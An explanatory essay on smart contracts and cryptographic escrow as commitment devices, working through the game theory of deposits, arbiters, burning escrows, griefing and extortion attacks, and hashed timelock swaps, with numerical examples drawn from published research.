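# Smart contracts and cryptographic escrow as commitment devices: how code binds a promise or a threat, and how to judge whether it holds

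## Promises, threats and the code that enforces them

A commitment device is an arrangement that removes a party's option to break its word, or leaves it worse off for doing so. Courts, hostages, bonds and public vows have all served as commitment devices. Since the mid-2010s people have also used smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold funds and move them only as their code specifies. A smart contract can work as an escrow, keeping an asset outside either party's control until stated conditions are met. It can also hold a deposit that a party loses if it breaks its commitment. Anyone with a little cryptocurrency can set up a smart contract without asking permission, and it works as well for a threat as for a promise.

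The theory is much older than the technology. Schelling (1980) developed it in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, using the example of a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Announcing that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, because the seller knows he would rather pay $17,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, and even at $16,001 he does better to walk away. The seller can therefore take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer gains this advantage by publicly and irrevocably worsening his own position.

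The buyer is believable because refusing a higher price will still be in his interest when the moment comes. Threats rarely have this property by themselves. Schelling kept the word "threat" for an act that the threatener would prefer not to carry out when the time came. A householder who says he will call the police on a trespasser is only giving a warning, since he would call them anyway. If he says he will blow up the house with both of them in it, the trespasser can reasonably ignore him, unless the householder has somehow left himself no choice. Promises fail in the same way. A kidnapper may want to free his prisoner, and the prisoner may sincerely want to promise silence, but both know that the prisoner will gain by talking once he is free. Without some way to bind the prisoner, they can't make a deal. Schelling's general rule is that an agreement needs an enforceable promise wherever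 it leaves anyone an incentive to cheat.

### Two ways to bind oneself

One way to commit is to remove the option of backing out. A driver who enters a junction too fast to stop cannot yield, so the other driver will yield if he or she sees this in time. The other way is to keep the option but attach a penalty to it, as the house buyer did. Schelling treated the two as ends of one scale, with removal equivalent to a penalty so large that no one would choose to pay it. To bind a party, any smaller penalty must still exceed what the party would gain by going back on its word. Otherwise, the party loses money to the penalty without being bound by it.

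The size test can determine who is able to make a convincing threat. In one of Schelling's games, one player needs a penalty above 3 to make a threat convincing and the other needs one above 4. If the only available penalty is between 3 and 4, only the first player can make a convincing threat. Similarly, a party that cannot raise a large enough deposit cannot bind itself this way, however sincere it is.

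Schelling also noted that the seller can undo the bet in his example by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party gains by accepting, because it would collect nothing from a sale at $16,000, and the bargaining range is then back where it started. Code helps because nobody can pay a program to waive a rule unless its programmers made that rule waivable. But the program has to send a forfeited deposit somewhere. If the money goes to a person, that person may be willing to bargain, and if it goes to a friend of the depositor (or to the depositor under another name), there is no real penalty. Destroying the money avoids both problems but compensates nobody.

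*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how people and machines might cooperate better, calls a commitment device "soft" if it changes a party's incentives and "hard" if it removes an option. It also draws two distinctions that matter for smart contracts. A commitment is unilateral if one party can make it alone, and multilateral if it takes effect only when several parties consent, as with an ordinary legal contract. A commitment is unconditional if it fixes what a party will do regardless of what happens, and conditional if the party's conduct depends on events or on what others do.

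Dafoe and colleagues use the example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An unconditional pledge to cooperate is useless because the other player still does better by defecting. A pledge to cooperate if and only if the other player cooperates gives that player a reason to cooperate, since the only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Dafoe and colleagues note that such unilateral conditional commitments are powerful but usually much harder to construct, probably because a party has to bind itself to a whole pattern of behaviour. Several conditional commitments can also form a collective agreement. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating US state commits to give its presidential electors to the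 winner of the national vote if enough other states commit to the same.

Conditions are easy to write in a program. A crowdfunding contract that returns every pledge unless the total reaches a target has the same structure as the compact, and a beginner can write it in an afternoon. Threats are also unilateral conditional commitments, so any technology that makes it easy to credibly promise cooperation in return for cooperation also makes it easy to credibly threaten to hurt someone unless they pay.

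### From vending machines to blockchains

The computer scientist and legal scholar Nick Szabo proposed moving contracts into code in the early 1990s. In *Smart Contracts* (1994), he defined a smart contract as a computerized transaction protocol that executes a contract's terms. His aims included lowering enforcement costs and reducing the need for trusted intermediaries. In a longer essay with the same main title, Szabo (1996) redefined the term as a set of promises in digital form, together with the protocols by which the parties perform them. He added that "smart" did not imply artificial intelligence.

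Szabo saw the vending machine as the ancestor of smart contracts. It takes coins and hands over goods without a clerk or a court, and it is safe as long as the money in the till is worth less than the cost of breaking in. This is Schelling's size test, with the thief as the party who might breach. Szabo called security reactive if it works after a breach, as when a court orders an agency to seize a debtor's property. Proactive security makes the breach itself expensive, as a lock does. He wanted contracts to withstand what he called rational breach, in which a party has calculated that it would gain by breaching. One of his examples was a car loan with the lien built into the car, so that the keys stop working for a borrower who stops paying. He conceded that the code would need exceptions, since a car should not be disabled while travelling at 75 miles an hour, and it is still difficult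 to write down every such exception in advance.

Szabo had no neutral computer on which to run these programs. A vending company owns its machine and can reprogram it. A blockchain is an attempt at a computer that no single party owns. Arbitrum's *Build a decentralized app with Solidity (Quickstart)*, a programming tutorial, describes Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, as a network of computers (nodes) that jointly maintain a public data structure, changing it one transaction at a time. A user signs each transaction with a secret key. A block producer (the miner or validator whose turn it is) chooses which waiting transactions enter the next block, and in what order. Every node then runs the same transactions itself and rejects the block if the results break the rules. The record is therefore hard for any one participant to falsify.

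Setting up a smart contract on such a network takes three steps.

1. *Deployment.* The author sends a transaction that contains the program and pays a fee. The program receives an address of its own, like an account number. From then on its code stays as it is, unless the author built in a way to replace it.
2. *Funding.* Somebody sends money to that address. An ordinary account has an owner with a secret key, but a contract's account has none, so the money can leave only by a route that the code provides.
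3. *Triggering.* Somebody sends a transaction to the address. As LeftAsExercise's *Smart contracts and the Ethereum virtual machine* (2021) sets out, each node checks whether the address holds code, adds any incoming money to the contract's balance, and only then runs the program, which can already spend what has just arrived. If a condition fails, the program can abort.

A smart contract runs only when a transaction calls it. If the rule is "refund the buyer if the seller has not delivered by Friday," someone has to send a transaction after the deadline and pay the fee to trigger the refund. The rule therefore binds only if someone has a reason to do so.

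Visibility is probably the most useful property of a smart contract as a commitment device. Schelling insisted that a commitment the other side cannot see is a needless loss of freedom, yet most of his real-world examples were hard to observe clearly. It was uncertain, for instance, how angry union members would be if their leaders settled for less. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) point out in *Game theory on the blockchain* that anyone can inspect the state of every contract at any time. The other party can therefore confirm the size of the deposit and read the rules that govern it, although reading code correctly takes skill.

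A cryptographic commitment lets a party fix a choice publicly now without disclosing it until later, as a sealed-bid auction requires. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data or find different data with the same hash. A bidder takes her bid, say 120, attaches a long random number, and publishes only the hash of the two together. (Without the random number, rivals could hash every plausible bid and look for a match.) When bidding closes, she reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that she has not changed her bid. In 1994, Szabo listed "bit commitment", the simplest version of this technique, among his building blocks. The technique binds her to a value but not to an action, so she can still decline to reveal a bid she regrets. Preventing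 that requires a deposit that she loses if she does not reveal her bid.

A contract also can't check on its own whether a parcel arrived or who won an election, because it can read only what is on the blockchain. Chainlink, which sells a solution to this problem, explains the limit in *Smart Contracts and External Data*. If the program fetched a figure from a website, nodes that asked at slightly different moments could get different answers and would then disagree about the correct state of the record. An oracle, which may be a person, a vote or a data feed, therefore has to put the fact on the blockchain as a transaction, so that all nodes work from the same input. In an example from the Ethereum documentation page *Oracles*, Alice bets 20 ether (Ethereum's currency) on a presidential election and gets paid only after an oracle confirms the result. Whoever controls the oracle controls the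 payout, so any assessment of who can still change the outcome has to include them.

### The same device in a trade and in a threat

Suppose a seller can supply a good for 60 and sell it for 100 to a buyer who values it at 150. If the trade goes through, the seller gains 40 and the buyer gains 50. But the seller wants payment in advance. Once paid, she keeps 40 if she delivers and 100 if she does not, so breaking her promise saves her the 60 it costs to supply the good. A buyer who foresees this will not pay, and they lose a joint gain of 90 because the seller cannot make a believable promise to deliver.

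Now the seller locks a deposit in a smart contract, which returns it if she delivers and takes it if she doesn't. Breach leaves her with 100 minus the deposit, and delivery leaves her with 40, so she prefers to deliver if the deposit is more than 60. This threshold doesn't depend on the price, because she has the buyer's 100 either way. It doesn't depend on the buyer's valuation either, though that would matter for compensation. A deposit of 70 is enough to make her prefer delivery, since breach would leave her with 30, but a buyer who receives the forfeited 70 is still 30 short of what he paid.

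The calculation assumes that someone can establish for certain whether the goods arrived, and escrow designs differ mainly in what they do when no one can. It also assumes that the deposit keeps its value of 70. If the seller posts it in a currency that then loses a fifth of its value, the deposit is worth 56 and she is better off keeping the goods.

Suppose the seller is replaced by someone who threatens damage unless he is paid 50. Carrying out the threat would cost the victim 80 and the threatener 20. With no deposit, the victim should refuse, because the threatener would then lose 20 by attacking and nothing by giving up, so he would give up. Now suppose he first locks 25 in a contract that takes the money if he gives up without payment. Any deposit above 20 makes giving up cost him more than attacking. With 25 locked, he will attack if refused, so a victim who understands the contract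 pays 50 to avoid losing 80.

| | Keeps its word | Breaks it, no deposit | Breaks it, with deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller paid 100 in advance, deposit 70 | +40 | +100 | +30 |
| Threatener whose victim refuses, deposit 25 | −20 | 0 | −25 |

In both rows, the deposit must exceed the gain from breach, which is 60 for the seller and 20 for the threatener. This holds even though the threatener's breach consists of not carrying out the threat. Schelling thought it best to regard threat and promise as names for different aspects of one tactic. Extortion shows why, because the threat works only if it comes with a promise to leave the victim alone after payment. A victim who expects a second demand, or an attack regardless, has much less reason to pay the first time. A careful extortionist would therefore keep his deposit locked for a while after payment and forfeit it if he attacked anyway.

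A threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the victim. Schelling rejected the opposite view, and Slantchev (2014) disproves it in *Credible Commitments*, his lecture notes on threats and promises. Had the attack cost the threatener 200, a deposit of 201 would have made the threat credible, and the victim, still facing a loss of 80, would still have paid 50. If the threat succeeds, the threatener neither bears the cost of the attack nor loses the deposit. If it fails, because the victim has not read the contract or has already bound himself not to pay, both sides suffer for nothing. The order in which they deploy their contracts therefore matters.

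### What a contract cannot reach

A smart contract controls only the funds and permissions placed in it. When Vitalik Buterin introduced Ethereum in 2014, he described such a contract as an automated agent with an address and a balance, a definition quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Smart Contracts*. The contract can move that balance, but it cannot ship a seller's goods or physically stop someone from carrying out a threat.

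This especially limits the hard kind of commitment. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach model a contract as a cut in a game tree. The player who deploys it deletes some of his own future moves, and the others respond to what remains. In their simplest example, the first player commits to ruin both sides unless the second chooses the outcome the first prefers, and the second gives way. The model suits games played on a blockchain, where the moves are transfers and votes that a contract can block. A seller of a digital token, for example, can put it in the contract and lose the ability to withhold it. But no code can make it impossible for a seller to leave a crate of machine parts in the warehouse. It can only charge him for doing so, and the commitment then depends again on the size of the charge.

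Whether the deposit is large enough also depends on facts that do not appear in the contract, such as a rival buyer's offer. The figure of 60 holds only if a cheating seller gains nothing beyond the saved cost of supply. If a rival offers her 140 for the same crate, she can take the first buyer's 100, spend 60 on supply, sell to the rival and forfeit her deposit of 70. She finishes with 110, instead of the 40 she would earn by delivering to the first buyer. To deter her, the deposit now has to exceed 140.

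## Escrow with deposits

Even a large enough deposit deters the seller only if the contract takes it when she fails to ship. Someone has to report whether she shipped the crate, but a seller who kept it has a reason to say she sent it, and a buyer who received it has a reason to say it never came.

Computer scientists call this the fair-exchange problem. *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) defines an exchange as fair if each side gets the other's item or neither gets anything, even when one of them cheats. Pagnia and Gärtner argued in a 1999 technical report that two parties cannot guarantee a fair exchange without a third party they both trust. Roughly, whatever order the two send things in, at some point one of them has everything he wants and still owes the other something, and he can stop there. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved a similar result for networks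 in which messages always arrive within a known time, so slow delivery is not the root cause.

Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner describe two strangers who want to reveal their identities to each other at the same time. A third party can collect both identity cards and then forward them. A smart contract can collect and forward the items itself if both are on the blockchain, as when two people swap tokens. For physical goods, the traders can bring in a person to weigh evidence, or they can give up guaranteeing the exchange and arrange the payoffs so that a cheater loses money. The designs below use one or both of these approaches. The running example is still the crate that costs the seller 60, sells for 100 and is worth 150 to the buyer.

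### An arbiter with one of three keys

In the simplest escrow, the buyer sends the money to a mediator, as buyers did on the drug market Silk Road. Goldfeder, Bonneau and colleagues point out in *Escrow protocols for cryptocurrencies* that such a mediator can keep the money. In a better-known arrangement, the buyer, the seller and the mediator each hold one key to an address, and any two keys can move the money in it. The buyer pays 100 into the address and the seller ships the goods. If both are content, they sign the payment to the seller together and the mediator does nothing. If they disagree, the mediator looks at evidence such as tracking numbers and delivery receipts, and signs with whichever of them he believes.

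Goldfeder and colleagues claim that the mediator in this design cannot move the money unless the buyer or the seller cooperates. This is a security property, and they do not claim an equilibrium. The incentives are good if the mediator is honest and usually right, because a seller who keeps the crate then gets nothing instead of 40, and a buyer who falsely complains still pays.

No arrangement of keys protects a trader against a mediator who colludes with the other side, since a mediator must be able to overrule the loser. In the example, a seller who plans to keep the crate profits if she can bribe the mediator for less than 60. A buyer who already has the crate would pay up to 100. Bisq, a program through which strangers trade bitcoin for ordinary money or other cryptocurrencies, originally used three keys but dropped that arrangement for this reason. Bisq Wiki's *Arbitration* explains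 that a malicious arbitrator could have taken every offer under a false name and then ruled in his own favour, so Bisq had to limit the job to a few highly trusted contributors.

The mediator can also refuse to rule until someone bribes him. Goldfeder and colleagues counter this with a bond equal to the payment. The mediator can recover the bond only with a secret that the buyer and seller chose, and taking the payment out of escrow makes that secret public. He therefore loses 100 if the dispute is never settled. But he has to lock up 100 for every trade, including the great majority that need no mediator. The bond also doesn't deter corrupt rulings, because he recovers it whichever way he rules. Another option is a panel, for which each side chooses the same number of mediators and both agree on a tie-breaker, so that a cheat has to corrupt a majority.

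### Burning the deposits

The second design has no arbiter. In the forum post *Escrow*, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, satoshi, sketched a version in which the seller cannot spend the payment until the buyer releases it. The buyer can never take it back and can only "burn the money out of spite by never releasing it." Zimbeck (2014), in *Two Party double deposit trustless escrow in cryptographic networks and Bitcoin*, added deposits from both sides in a system called BitHalo. The manual for Vyper, a language for writing smart contracts, includes a version as a teaching example, *Safe Remote Purchases*. The seller locks twice the price, and the buyer locks the price plus an equal deposit. The contract pays out when the buyer confirms receipt.

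In the crate trade with smaller deposits, the seller locks 70 and the buyer locks 150, which is the price of 100 plus a deposit of 50. If the buyer confirms, he gets his 50 back and the seller gets 170. If he doesn't, the contract destroys all 220. (In some versions it holds the money forever instead, so the two could still haggle over it later.) The table includes the value of the crate and the cost of supplying it.

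| | Buyer confirms | Buyer does not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Seller ships | buyer +50, seller +40 | buyer 0, seller −130 |
| Seller keeps the crate | buyer −100, seller +100 | buyer −150, seller −70 |

*The exploding Nash 2-of-2 NashX equilibrium*, a short description of one such scheme, gives the usual argument that because an unhappy trader can destroy everything, neither trader gains from a scam and both will cooperate. A seller who keeps the crate does lose 70 if an angry buyer destroys everything, whereas honest trade would have earned her 40.

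In the bottom row, the cheated buyer loses 150 if he burns the money and 100 if he falsely confirms, so confirming recovers 50. His threat to burn is a threat in Schelling's strict sense because carrying it out would leave him worse off. If he cares only about money and will never deal with this seller again, he will confirm. A seller who expects this will keep the crate, so a buyer who foresees the outcome won't enter the trade.

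Real buyers are sometimes angry enough to burn 50. If the seller puts the chance of that at p, keeping the crate earns her 100 − 170p on average, which is less than 40 when p exceeds about 35%. Raising her deposit to 200 lowers the threshold to 20%. So the design can work where buyers have a reputation for spite, or where sellers expect it for other reasons. The earlier calculation, in which any deposit above 60 was enough, assumed that breach always led to forfeiture.

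Goharshady (2021), in *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties*, found the same weakness in the BitHalo type of contract, where both traders report whether the goods arrived. At a price of 100, the buyer locks 200 and the seller 100. If both report delivery, the seller gets the price. If both report non-delivery, each gets a refund. If the reports conflict, the contract burns all 300. Telling the truth is an equilibrium if the reports are simultaneous, as they are in the informal argument for this contract, because each trader does best to match an honest report from the other. But transactions on a blockchain arrive in an order that everyone can see, so a seller who has shipped nothing can report delivery first. The buyer must then choose between losing 100 by agreeing and losing 200 by telling the truth. A buyer who has the goods can likewise report non-delivery first. The trader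 who has the faster connection or pays the higher fee has the advantage.

Sealing the reports with hashes, which keeps bids secret in an auction, doesn't solve this. Goharshady shows that it fails because the lying seller, unlike a bidder, wants the other side to know what she has committed to. She can send the buyer the number behind her hash. If the programmers deter that by awarding all the money to anyone who submits the other side's secret early, she can keep the number to herself and lock ten times the price in a second contract, which she can recover only by proving that her sealed report was "delivered". The buyer reads the second contract and infers that she has reported delivery.

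Goharshady generalizes this attack, proving that on any blockchain that can run arbitrary programs, the seller can extort the buyer in every escrow for physical goods between two rational parties with no third party. The proof uses two side contracts. The first returns the seller's deposit only if she plays the "delivered" strategy in that contract. The second pays the buyer if he can show that she played differently in the real escrow. The deposits have to exceed anything she could gain by deviating. For the contract just described, Goharshady's formulas give deposits of 401 and 803, so she has to lock up 1,204 to steal 100, though she gets the deposits back.

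The theorem depends on how it defines escrow and rationality. It assumes that a buyer who contradicts the seller always ends up worse off than one who pays and gets nothing, and that the buyer cares only about his payoff from this trade. An arbiter, a reputation to protect or stubbornness would each invalidate the proof. Even so, rearranging the payouts cannot fix the burning design as long as the contract involves only two self-interested traders.

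### Refusing to confirm

A buyer can exploit the design too. If the crate arrives and he doesn't confirm, he loses the 50 he would have got back, and the seller loses 170. This is called griefing, which means harming someone else at a cost to oneself, with no direct gain. Vitalik Buterin proposed measuring it by the griefing factor, which *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* defines as the harm done divided by the attacker's own cost. Here it is 170/50, or 3.4.

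With the larger deposits of the Vyper example, a buyer who stays silent after delivery loses the price and costs the seller three times the price, as *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) notes. The paper uses a computer-checked proof to verify a contract of this type. The proof covers only the case where both traders follow the protocol to the end, so it gives a seller no assurance about a buyer who stays silent.

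A buyer can try to exploit the imbalance by demanding a refund of 100, outside the escrow, in return for confirming. If the seller pays, she finishes at −60, because she has supplied the crate for nothing. If she refuses and he withholds confirmation as threatened, she finishes at −130. A purely self-interested seller who believed the threat would pay.

On its own, the extortionist's threat is as weak as the cheated buyer's, since refusing to confirm costs 50 in both cases. But he can strengthen it by locking 60 in a second contract. He forfeits the 60 if he confirms without a refund, or if he takes the refund and then fails to confirm. Giving in would now cost him 60, while holding out would cost only 50. An honest buyer can't protect himself in the same way. He would like to commit to confirming if the crate arrives and burning the money if it doesn't, but a contract can't check whether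 the crate arrived. It can check whether a refund was paid on the blockchain, so code can bind the extortionist's threat more easily than the honest buyer's.

Changing the buyer's deposit trades one problem for another. Raising it from 50 to 170 lowers the griefing factor to 1, but a cheated buyer then recovers 170 by confirming, so he has even less reason to burn. With no deposit, as in satoshi's sketch, a cheated buyer loses nothing by burning, but a buyer who has received his goods also loses nothing by staying silent.

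### Goods that a contract can check

A contract can check delivery itself if the good is a file whose hash everyone knows beforehand. In *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018) built an escrow that uses this check.

1. The seller publishes a contract containing the price and the hash of the file, and locks a deposit.
2. The buyer locks the price and a deposit of his own.
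3. The seller sends him the file directly, encrypted and marked with her secret key, so that he can later prove what she sent.
4. He hashes the file and compares the result with the published hash. If he accepts, the seller gets the price and both get their deposits back.
5. If he complains, he submits what she sent and the contract checks it. If the file is wrong, he gets everything back and she loses her deposit. If it is right, she gets the price and he loses his deposit.

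Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari claim that, for any deposits above zero, honest behaviour by both parties is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a pair of plans in which each player does the best they can from every point in the game onwards. The contrast with burning is clearest when the seller sends the wrong file. If the price is 100 and the buyer's deposit is 50, the buyer recovers all 150 by complaining and only 50 by accepting, so he will complain, and the seller knows it.

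The claim is less secure when the seller sends garbage that her key did not produce. The contract can't verify whether she sent it or the buyer made it up, so a complaint destroys both deposits and the price. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari have the honest buyer complain anyway, but their list of his moves omits accepting a delivery he knows to be worthless. The protocol allows him to accept, and he would then lose 100 instead of 150, which is the burning problem again. A seller who owns the file may not bother to cheat, since copying it costs her almost nothing, but one who has only the hash has a strong incentive to do so. A contract that pays only when the decryption key appears on the blockchain avoids this gap.

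The other main assumption is that the buyer knows the right hash before he sees the file. This is reasonable for a published software package but much less so for a commissioned report. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari suggest extending the method to physical goods by selling the digital key to a locked box. The buyer then has to trust whoever vouches that the goods were inside when the box was locked.

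### A wager before a fallible arbiter

The contract in Schwartzbach's *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) keeps an arbiter for disputes and makes the buyer and seller bet on the ruling. The buyer initially locks only the price. If he stays silent, the contract eventually treats the goods as delivered and pays the seller, so he can't block her payment by doing nothing. If the goods haven't arrived, he can open a dispute by adding a stake. The seller can then concede, which returns the price and the stake to him, or match the stake and send the case to the arbiter. The winner receives the price and their own stake, and the loser's stake pays the arbiter.

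Suppose the arbiter rules wrongly with probability 0.1 and the stake is 50. A seller who kept the crate and fights the dispute wins 100 one time in ten and loses 50 the other nine times, an average loss of 35. She does better by giving up, and better still by shipping the crate in the first place and earning 40. An honest seller gains 85 on average by fighting a false complaint, so she fights. The buyer's threat to complain is credible because complaining, unlike burning, gets his money back.

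In general, if the arbiter errs with probability e, the stake must be more than 100e/(1 − e) to make a false claim to the price unprofitable. It must also be less than 100(1 − e)/e, or an honest trader would rather give up than risk it. Schwartzbach proves that honest behaviour is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium between these limits. They leave no room for a stake once the arbiter is wrong half the time, and no other way of dividing the stakes can rescue an arbiter that bad. (One payoff in the proof is off: a buyer who loses a false dispute should still be credited with the goods he has received. Correcting it gives the same lower limit.)

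Schwartzbach also considers a variant in which the winner takes both stakes. A false claim succeeds with probability e and then wins 100 plus the other side's stake, so a stake s must satisfy e(100 + s) < (1 − e)s, which gives s > 100e/(1 − 2e).

| Arbiter's error rate | Loser's stake goes to the arbiter | Winner takes both stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | between 11.1 and 900 | above 12.5 |
| 0.25 | between 33.3 and 300 | above 50 |
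| 0.4 | between 66.7 and 150 | above 200 |
| 0.45 | between 81.8 and 122.2 | above 450 |

The two rules are nearly the same with a good arbiter, but they require incompatible stakes with a poor one. At an error rate of 0.4, a stake of 200 is the minimum if the winner takes both stakes, but it is too large if the loser's stake goes to the arbiter, because an honest seller would then lose 20 on average by fighting a dispute. If the winner takes both, the stake has no upper limit in theory, since an honest trader always expects to profit from a dispute, but no money is left to pay the arbiter.

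These figures assume that traders care only about average gains and can always afford the stake. At an error rate of 0.4, an honest seller who stakes 200 has a 40% chance of losing it, along with the crate she has already shipped. Many small sellers would give up rather than take that risk, and a dishonest buyer who knew that would complain. The figures also assume that both traders know an upper limit on the error rate and that nobody can bribe the arbiter. If larger stakes lead cheats to forge better evidence, the error rate will rise with the stake.

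Schwartzbach shows that even a coin toss can replace the arbiter if the stake equals the price and the loser's stake does not go to the winner. A false claim then breaks even on average. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but nobody has a positive reason to choose it. Votes by paid jurors might do better, though Schwartzbach knew of no study that measured their error rate.

### Escrow in use

Goharshady says that people on Ethereum use escrows with a trusted third party more often than two-party ones, and suggests that they want a human to settle disputes. *Updating Escrow Demystifying the CDM multisig process* reports that many of the leading online drug markets have escrow with several keys.

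Bisq's current system is the most instructive, because it combines burning with arbitration. The escrow can't verify the payment, which is usually a bank transfer. In Bisq Wiki's worked example, two people trade 1 bitcoin and each locks a deposit of 0.15, so the escrow holds 1.3 in total. Only the two traders hold keys. Before the trade starts, they also sign a transaction that would send all 1.3 to addresses neither controls. Neither can use this transaction until 10 days have passed, or 20 if the trade involves ordinary money. After that, if a mediator can't get them to agree, either trader can publish it. An arbitrator then investigates and pays the winner 1.15 from his own funds, and the organisation that runs Bisq reimburses him if its token holders approve.

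Bisq Wiki describes this as a kind of mutually assured destruction, but unlike in the burning design, an honest trader who triggers it can expect to recover his money, which makes his threat believable. However, he has to trust the arbitrator's judgement and the token holders' willingness to pay. The arbitrator repays at most 0.5 bitcoin, and anyone owed more must apply to the organisation directly. Bisq Wiki's *Table of penalties* says that mediators' proposals generally leave the offender at least 5% of the trade amount, so that he has a reason to accept.

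Published dispute rates are scarce. In a message titled *Arbitrator*, Beams (2018), one of Bisq's arbitrators, estimated the share of trades that went to arbitration while arbitrators still held the third key. It was 15.5% in December 2017, peaked at 16.1% in January and fell to 9.2% by April 2018, when the network handled 976 trades. The estimates are rough because Beams doubled his own caseload to allow for a colleague's. He thought that fixing one software fault, which lost "payment sent" messages, would bring the rate down to 6%, so many of the disputes were probably not attempts to cheat. The figures also don't show how often the arbitrators ruled wrongly, which Schwartzbach's formula requires.

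Deposits also tie up money. The burning design locks 220 to trade a crate priced at 100, and the Vyper version locks 400. If capital costs 10% a year and delivery takes 20 days, that comes to about 1.2 and 2.2 per trade, which is small compared with the joint gain of 90. Finding the money is the larger burden. A seller with 100 crates in transit needs 7,000 for deposits of 70 per crate, or 20,000 under the Vyper rule, to earn a profit of 4,000. The wager ties up much less, because an undisputed trade locks only the price. If one trade in ten led to a full dispute with stakes of 50 a side, the stakes would add an average of 10 to the amount locked per trade. But each trader must be able to produce 50 before the deadline, because the contract treats a seller who does not answer a complaint as one who never shipped.

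## Hash locks and timelocks

Several of the escrows above fall back on a deadline when somebody stays silent. If both halves of a trade are on blockchains, a hashed timelock contract (HTLC) can replace the arbiter with a deadline and a secret. Suppose Bob wants to pay Alice 100 on condition that she reveals a secret number whose hash they both know.

1. Bob locks 100 in a contract that contains the hash and a deadline.
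2. Alice can take the 100 by publishing a transaction with the secret and her signature.
3. If the 100 is still there after the deadline, Bob can take it back with his signature alone.

*MAD-HTLC* (Tsabary, Yechieli and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard version in code, and it lets Alice claim the money even after the deadline. The other party can also claim it then, and the money goes to whichever claim a block producer records first. Alice can therefore lose the money even if she sends her claim before the deadline, if no block producer records it in time.

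### Two contracts make a swap

A Bitcoin forum user called TierNolan proposed this way of trading across blockchains in 2013. According to the 2025 survey *Enhancing Blockchain Cross Chain Interoperability*, the idea stayed largely theoretical for four years, but several cryptocurrency wallets now offer it. Say Alice and Bob want to exchange 1,000 worth of her bitcoin for 1,000 worth of his ether.

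1. Alice picks a secret and sends Bob its hash.
2. She locks her bitcoin. Bob can take it with the secret, and she can take it back after 48 hours.
3. Bob checks her contract and locks his ether under the same hash. Alice can take it with the secret, and he can take it back after 24 hours.
4. Alice takes the ether, which makes the secret public.
5. Bob copies the secret and takes the bitcoin.

If Alice never uses the secret, both of them get refunds. *Failure is (literally) an Option* (2021) treats the procedure as a hardened version of two-phase commit, a method for keeping several computers consistent. In two-phase commit, every computer first reports that it is ready, and a coordinator then tells them all to proceed. That method relies on honest reports, whereas here Bob can check for himself that Alice has locked her coins.

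The gap between the deadlines protects Bob, who learns the secret second. If both contracts expired after 24 hours, Alice could take the ether in the last minute and then race Bob for her own bitcoin. If hers expired first, she could recover the bitcoin and then use the secret to take the ether. With the gap, Bob has at least a day to act, provided Alice's claim goes through before his deadline. Alice also takes a risk if she publishes her claim just before the 24 hours are up. If Bob's refund goes through first, he has his ether back and also knows the secret that unlocks her bitcoin.

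Longer chains of trades need more deadlines. *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps with Improved Space and Local Time Complexity* (2019) quotes an example in which Alice pays Bob, Bob pays Carol and Carol pays Alice. Alice's contract expires after six units of time, Bob's after five, and each later contract in the ring expires sooner. Each unit has to be long enough for one party to notice a change on one blockchain and react on another, so the first person to lock money in a large swap may wait a long time to get it back.

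The example comes from *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (Herlihy, 2018), which calls a swap protocol atomic if it meets three conditions. All transfers take place if everyone follows the protocol. Nobody who follows it ends up worse off because others deviated. No group gains by deviating. Herlihy proved that such a protocol exists only if a path of transfers leads from each party to every other.

These guarantees are narrower than the word "atomic" suggests. A trader who follows the protocol has to be online at the right time, and Bob loses everything he put into the swap if he misses the day he has to use the secret. *Open problems in cross-chain protocols* (2021) argues that the parties are committed to the swap only during a window of time, and that nothing guarantees atomicity outside it. The guarantees also depend on a claim sent in time getting into a block.

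### Paying block producers to ignore a claim

Alice's claim is public while it is pending, and the contract doesn't oblige block producers to record it. Bob can publish a competing refund that has a large fee and is valid only after the deadline. Block producers can collect that fee only if Alice's claim hasn't already emptied the contract.

Tsabary and colleagues worked out how large the fee must be. Let f be the going fee for an ordinary transaction, a the fee Alice offers, b the fee Bob offers, and λ a block producer's share of all blocks. Take the last block before Bob's refund becomes valid. A producer who records Alice's claim earns a now and can expect λf from the following block, because Bob's refund is then worthless. If he records an ordinary transaction instead, he earns f now and can expect λb. He therefore does better to ignore Alice if

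b > (a − f)/λ + f.

The smallest producer is the hardest to bribe because he is the least likely to collect Bob's fee, so an offer that meets the condition for him meets it for every producer. Working backwards shows that the same condition holds in every earlier block. The fee Bob must offer therefore does not rise with the length of the deadline, and doubling the deadline would not help Alice.

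Tsabary and colleagues took an example contract from Lightning, a network for fast bitcoin payments that uses HTLCs to settle disputes. The contract held 2.684 bitcoin, or about $26,800 at the time, and the going fee was about 2.2 cents. They put the smallest producer's share at 1%. If Alice offers twice the going fee, Bob has to offer a little over 2.2/0.01 + 2.2 cents, or about $2.24. They found this opportunity by looking through real contracts and do not report that anyone took it.

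Alice can defend herself by paying a higher fee. Bob cannot offer more than the contract holds, so she is safe once her fee exceeds roughly 1% of that amount. In this example, that is $268, about 12,000 times the going fee. Tsabary and colleagues give a ratio of 13,400, which does not follow from their inputs. For the two sides of a real swap between bitcoin and ether, the safe fees were about 480 and 300 times the fees actually paid. Still, Bob must offer another dollar for each cent Alice adds, so she would have the advantage in a bidding war if she noticed it in time.

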